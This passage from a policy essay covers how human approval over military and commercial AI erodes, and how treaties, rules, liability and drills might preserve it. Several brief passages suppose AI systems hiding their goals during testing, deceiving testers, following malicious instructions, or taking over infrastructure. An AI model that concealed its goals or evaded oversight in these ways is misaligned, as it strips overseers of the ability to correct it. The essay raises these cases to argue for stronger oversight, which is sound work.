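Verification can deter cheating even if it isn't immediate. Suppose the two states play the original game every year, and each keeps human approval until it discovers that the other has dropped it, then drops it permanently too. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and 2 a year afterwards, instead of 3 every year. If its government values each year's payoff at 90% of the previous year's, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays secret for more than six years. At 80%, the limit is three years. But a government that expects a decisive war next year has little reason to care about later punishment.

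Inspecting a weapon's code would achieve little, because a state could replace it after the inspectors left. Armies would also refuse inspections that could show an enemy how to defeat their weapons. Some outward signs are harder to hide. A battery that always fires two seconds after a target appears can't have an officer checking each target, and a drone without a radio receiver can't receive permission to strike after launch.

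Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack, and file a digital fingerprint of the record with an international body. After a disputed strike, the army would produce the record, and the fingerprint would show whether it had been altered. The record could help show that a person approved the strike, but not that they had time to think. It would also provide no information about software that a state was saving for a major war.

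Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who also contributed to Xiao and colleagues, does not expect much openness soon about nuclear weapons and other strategic forces, because trust is too low. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and suggests that the two countries divide the process into steps and agree on red lines. Qi can imagine them eventually sharing some of their testing methods, which would show each country how carefully the other checks its systems without necessarily revealing how good those systems are.

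### Pledges between Washington and Beijing

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to begin official talks on AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that AI was also on the agenda for Xi's September visit to the White House. That month Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, proposed steps the two governments could take on acceptable military uses of AI.

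Experts from a US–China dialogue made similar proposals, calling for a red line around nuclear systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

The nuclear red line should be the easiest to accept, because it extends the understanding of November 2024 and a state with secure missile submarines would lose little speed by accepting it. Perry World House also thinks agreements may be more achievable on the use of AI with nuclear weapons than in other areas of AI or nuclear policy. The limit on cyberattacks would fill a gap, since Directive 3000.09 leaves out cyber capabilities, but compliance would be very hard to check because the victim of a cyberattack often can't tell who launched it, let alone whether a person approved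 it.

The hotline addresses this uncertainty. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Qi would limit the calls to essentials such as when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how sure each side is about the cause, and what it is doing to contain the damage. Arguments about blame would wait until later. A hotline makes accidents less dangerous, which slightly weakens each state's reason to keep human approval, but it would be reckless to leave accidents more dangerous just to discourage them.

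Regular talks could help even without a pledge. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two sides exchange assessments of specific risks and ways to reduce them, without negotiating. These exchanges might persuade a government that its expected losses are higher than it thought. Even though the rewards in the game wouldn't directly change, that could be enough to make keeping human approval the better choice.

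### Restraint by one side

A state could also restrain itself first and try to convince its rivals that it is sincere. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A promise to keep people in command of weapons is different but raises the same problem of credibility.

One method is to attach consequences to breaking the promise, for example by announcing it publicly. Patell and Guest argue that the gains from breaking the promise might still outweigh any damage to the country's reputation, and that a later government might have different aims. American voters might also not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

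A stronger method, called a foreclosure guarantee, makes the forbidden action difficult or impossible. In a missile force, this might mean keeping launch controls that two people must operate by hand and that have no connection to software. Replacing them would take years, and a rival might notice. A rule in a program offers no such assurance, because someone can change it in an afternoon.

Patell and Guest argue that such signals may help if they make rivals confident enough not to attack, even if rivals remain uncertain. They also point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. A state with secure submarines can accept the risk of manual launch controls even if no rival adopts them. Manual controls would be much riskier in air defence, where a few seconds can decide whether a missile gets through.

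## How does commercial competition erode the restrictions?

Two rival companies can face the same prisoner's dilemma over requiring human approval as two rival states. The companies' dilemma should be easier to solve because they usually share a government that can bind them both. But commercial pressure is less visible than military pressure, and limits on AI can weaken for years without anyone repealing them.

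### What review costs

Suppose a payments company's AI agent takes 2,000 actions a day, such as releasing a held payment, and a rule requires a person to check each one, which takes three minutes. The checks take 100 hours a day, or 12.5 eight-hour shifts. The agent runs all week and people work five days, so the company needs 17 or 18 reviewers. At $100,000 each, they cost about $1.75 million a year, or $2.40 per action. A competitor without the rule doesn't pay this and can charge its customers less.

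The first company can catch up without changing its written policy that a person must approve every action. If reviewers spent 30 seconds on each action, just over two people could review a day's actions. An auditor who looked only for signatures would still find one for every action.

The company could instead check a random 5% of actions, which takes five hours a day. If the agent took ten harmful actions, this would have a 40% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and with 60 harmful actions the chance would be 95%. Sampling is a reasonable defence against repeated misuse, but it would miss a single harmful action 95% of the time. To save money safely, a company would have to keep checking every action it can't reverse.

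### One permission at a time

Stix and colleagues advise operators to weigh the benefits of less human oversight against the risks. Operators see the benefits in their accounts every month, while the main risk is a disaster that may never have happened before, so the comparison tends to favour less oversight.

Small requests make the erosion worse. A utility might let an agent read outage reports, then message repair crews because staff waste an hour a day copying its messages by hand, then schedule the crews, then book the switching operations that their work requires. Suppose the utility approves any request that raises the worst damage the agent could do by no more than 10%, and one request arrives each month. After two years, the worst damage could be almost ten times what it was (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8). Managers would notice the increase if they compared each request with the agent's original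 permissions instead of last month's. Gradual disempowerment could consist of many such steps across an economy.

Staff may meanwhile lose the skill to take over from the AI. Researchers reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI to help detect them, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. The drop took only a few months, but the study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of it.

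Finally, a company may keep an AI system that it regrets installing. Suppose a system saves a bank $10 million a year but causes expected losses of $15 million a year. A bank that knew this would not install it. But if the bank finds out only after rebuilding its work around the system, and removal would cost $100 million, keeping it for ten years is cheaper, with an expected net loss of $50 million. Society can also drift into vulnerability this way, because the system keeps its access after people have learned that it is dangerous.

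Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes the same problem for governments. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible drawbacks of restraint grow, and he considers this dependence difficult to reverse. He is writing about limits on developing more advanced AI, which could let people keep using the systems they have. But a restriction on deployment that arrives late has to remove systems already in use.

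### Cheap Chinese models

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run it. Chinese companies make many of the best and cheapest open-weight models. In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

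In November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes three of these companies. Airbnb's assistant, based on Alibaba's models, handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash said it had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

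The chairmen compare US companies' use of Chinese AI models to the earlier spread of network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes the warning that if Chinese models become established in the same way, removing them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

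Evidence from companies is less alarming. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to a different model almost immediately. An observer told Fortune (2026) in July that companies were trying alternative models for particular tasks rather than replacing American models outright. Finding the models may take longer than replacing them, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product for other companies, and a water utility that buys the product may never learn which model it contains.

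The case is evidence of how fast a cheap model can spread, but none of the three companies runs critical infrastructure. The chairmen's other precedent does involve such infrastructure. Cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI became common among operators of power grids, water systems and pipelines before the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025.

Buyers who choose a model on price can also miss differences in safety. Agents based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. A company that switches from a model on the developer's servers to one it runs itself also escapes the developer's monitoring and terms of use, so a restriction stops applying without anyone repealing it.

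The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The ban would close one route to dependence, but it would not limit what a model controls, and an American model in the same control room would have the same opportunity for takeover. If the ban pushed utilities towards the same two or three American models, one fault could disable more utilities at once. The chairmen's proposal for an AI "bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product, would do more to prevent takeover, because a regulator could use it to cap how much of a sector one model runs.

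The Trump administration is considering a weaker step, which would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post describes this as a way to discourage reliance on the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. So dependence on these models may already be making a restriction harder to adopt.

### The case for expecting slow adoption

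Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to enter dangerous work slowly. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity, which did not noticeably raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

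Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow adoption further, because complex models fail in ways that tests miss. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. During testing, the tool had used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They also listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

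Narayanan and Kapoor think competition need not erode the restrictions. Companies in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking once competed by cutting safety because other people bore the cost of accidents, and they stopped when regulation made them bear it themselves. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that poorly controlled AI will usually make too many errors to be good business.

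They apply similar reasoning to misalignment, arguing that a company won't give a system important decisions until it has performed reliably in less critical work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before it controlled anything important. They accept that a system might deceive its testers, but consider this an engineering problem that AI can help solve.

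Like people who fear that restrictions will erode, Narayanan and Kapoor think that when a rule requires approval of every action, the reviewer usually ends up approving actions without really checking them, or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, least privilege (giving a system only the access it needs) and circuit breakers that stop a system at a set threshold.

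### What the adoption figures support

The figures on full autonomy fit their prediction. In a survey reported in Deloitte's *Tech trends 2026*, only 11% of organisations had agents in production, and the obstacles included old computer systems and inadequate governance. The Bank of England's survey likewise found that broad autonomy was rare among financial firms. Poor reliability is probably one reason. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors have proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because it lags behind.

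But many more firms in the Bank's survey had agents with some limited authority to act. If firms loosened their limits gradually, they would pass through these middle levels, and a single survey can't show how quickly they are doing so. Comparable figures for utilities are scarce. Federal auditors have found AI tools spreading through the protected networks of American grid companies, and New York's regulator began collecting reports only this autumn. Suppliers also build AI into equipment that utilities already use, so even cautious managers don't fully control how fast it is adopted.

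AI adoption is slow partly because of rules. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed until December 2027. If they are right, governments have a reason to keep such rules even while adoption is slow.

Regulated industries can also cut corners under competition. Boeing, competing with Airbus, sold its 737 MAX partly on the promise that pilots of earlier 737s wouldn't need simulator training, and agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if they did. Its pilots' manuals didn't mention software that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing then lost billions of dollars, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but this correction came after the crashes. After an AI takeover, regulators might have no power to correct anything.

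Some of their assumptions also leave out the cases that matter most for takeover. Their analysis excludes military AI. A system that hides its goals could perform perfectly in less critical work and then be trusted with critical work. They predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but an AI has since outdone professional fundraisers, though the donors gave up little. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) accepts that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational adoption. The same is true of an AI system that breaks in by itself.

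*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work but argues that it is still not a normal technology, because it may change human life more than any earlier one. Because slow adoption gives regulators time to act, it is a reason to write the rules before companies depend on the systems.

### Rules, liability and drills

If a rule binds every competitor, none of them can gain an advantage by dropping it. If both payments companies have to spend $1.75 million on review, neither gains on the other, and their customers pay slightly more. The rule has to cover the quality of review, or companies will compete by making their reviewers work faster. It could limit how many actions one person may approve in a shift. Similarly, American airlines can't undercut each other by flying airliners with one pilot, because federal regulations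 require at least two.

The restrictions should be easier to maintain at utilities than at banks, because most households can't choose which company's wires serve them. A regulator can let the local company recover the cost of reviewers through its prices. But a utility that cuts staff often keeps the savings until the regulator next sets its prices, so it still has some incentive to cut reviewers.

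Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race each other in civilian uses of AI, because accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. They point out that nuclear weapons led to an arms race but nuclear power didn't. This is a good argument about accidents such as blackouts, but an AI takeover that began in one country's power grid could spread to other countries.

They are also wary of what they call extraordinary interventions, which act before any harm has occurred, burden people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. A statute barring AI from final payments would do only the first, since it would go through a legislature and bind the institutions whose systems could cause the harm. Lobbying may be the greater obstacle. Barnett expects AI companies to oppose limits and perhaps use their own systems to sway the public, though he considers their influence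 reversible.

Liability makes a careless company pay for the damage it does to others, but only up to what it owns. Suppose the payments agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and human review halves that chance. Review then prevents an expected $5 million of damage a year and costs $1.75 million. But a company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so review saves it an expected $500,000 a year, and it makes more money by dropping review. If the law required the company to insure against the full $10 billion, an insurer who understood the risk would charge at least $5 million a year more without review, so the company would keep review.

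Insurers can also inspect what they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, examined the boilers it covered, which gave owners a reason to maintain them. However, insurers set prices from past losses, and AI agents have little loss history. In late 2025 some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from certain policies. Neither liability nor insurance can put a price on the risk of a takeover, because nobody could sue or collect afterwards.

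Regular drills without AI address the loss of skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after it found an increase in handling errors. American grid rules already require regional coordinators to hold two exercises a year on restoring power after a collapse, so regulators could require companies to do some of these with their AI switched off. Barnett warns that governments have no clear signal of when they are about to lose the option of restraint, but in a single control room a failed drill can show that the staff can no longer work without the system.

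Few companies would keep up such drills voluntarily. If a control room needs ten dispatchers without AI and four with it, a company that must pass the drill has to keep the other six trained and available, which uses up much of the money AI saves. A regulator would therefore have to require every company to run the drills. Some would need to be unannounced, because otherwise a company could bring back retired dispatchers for the day.
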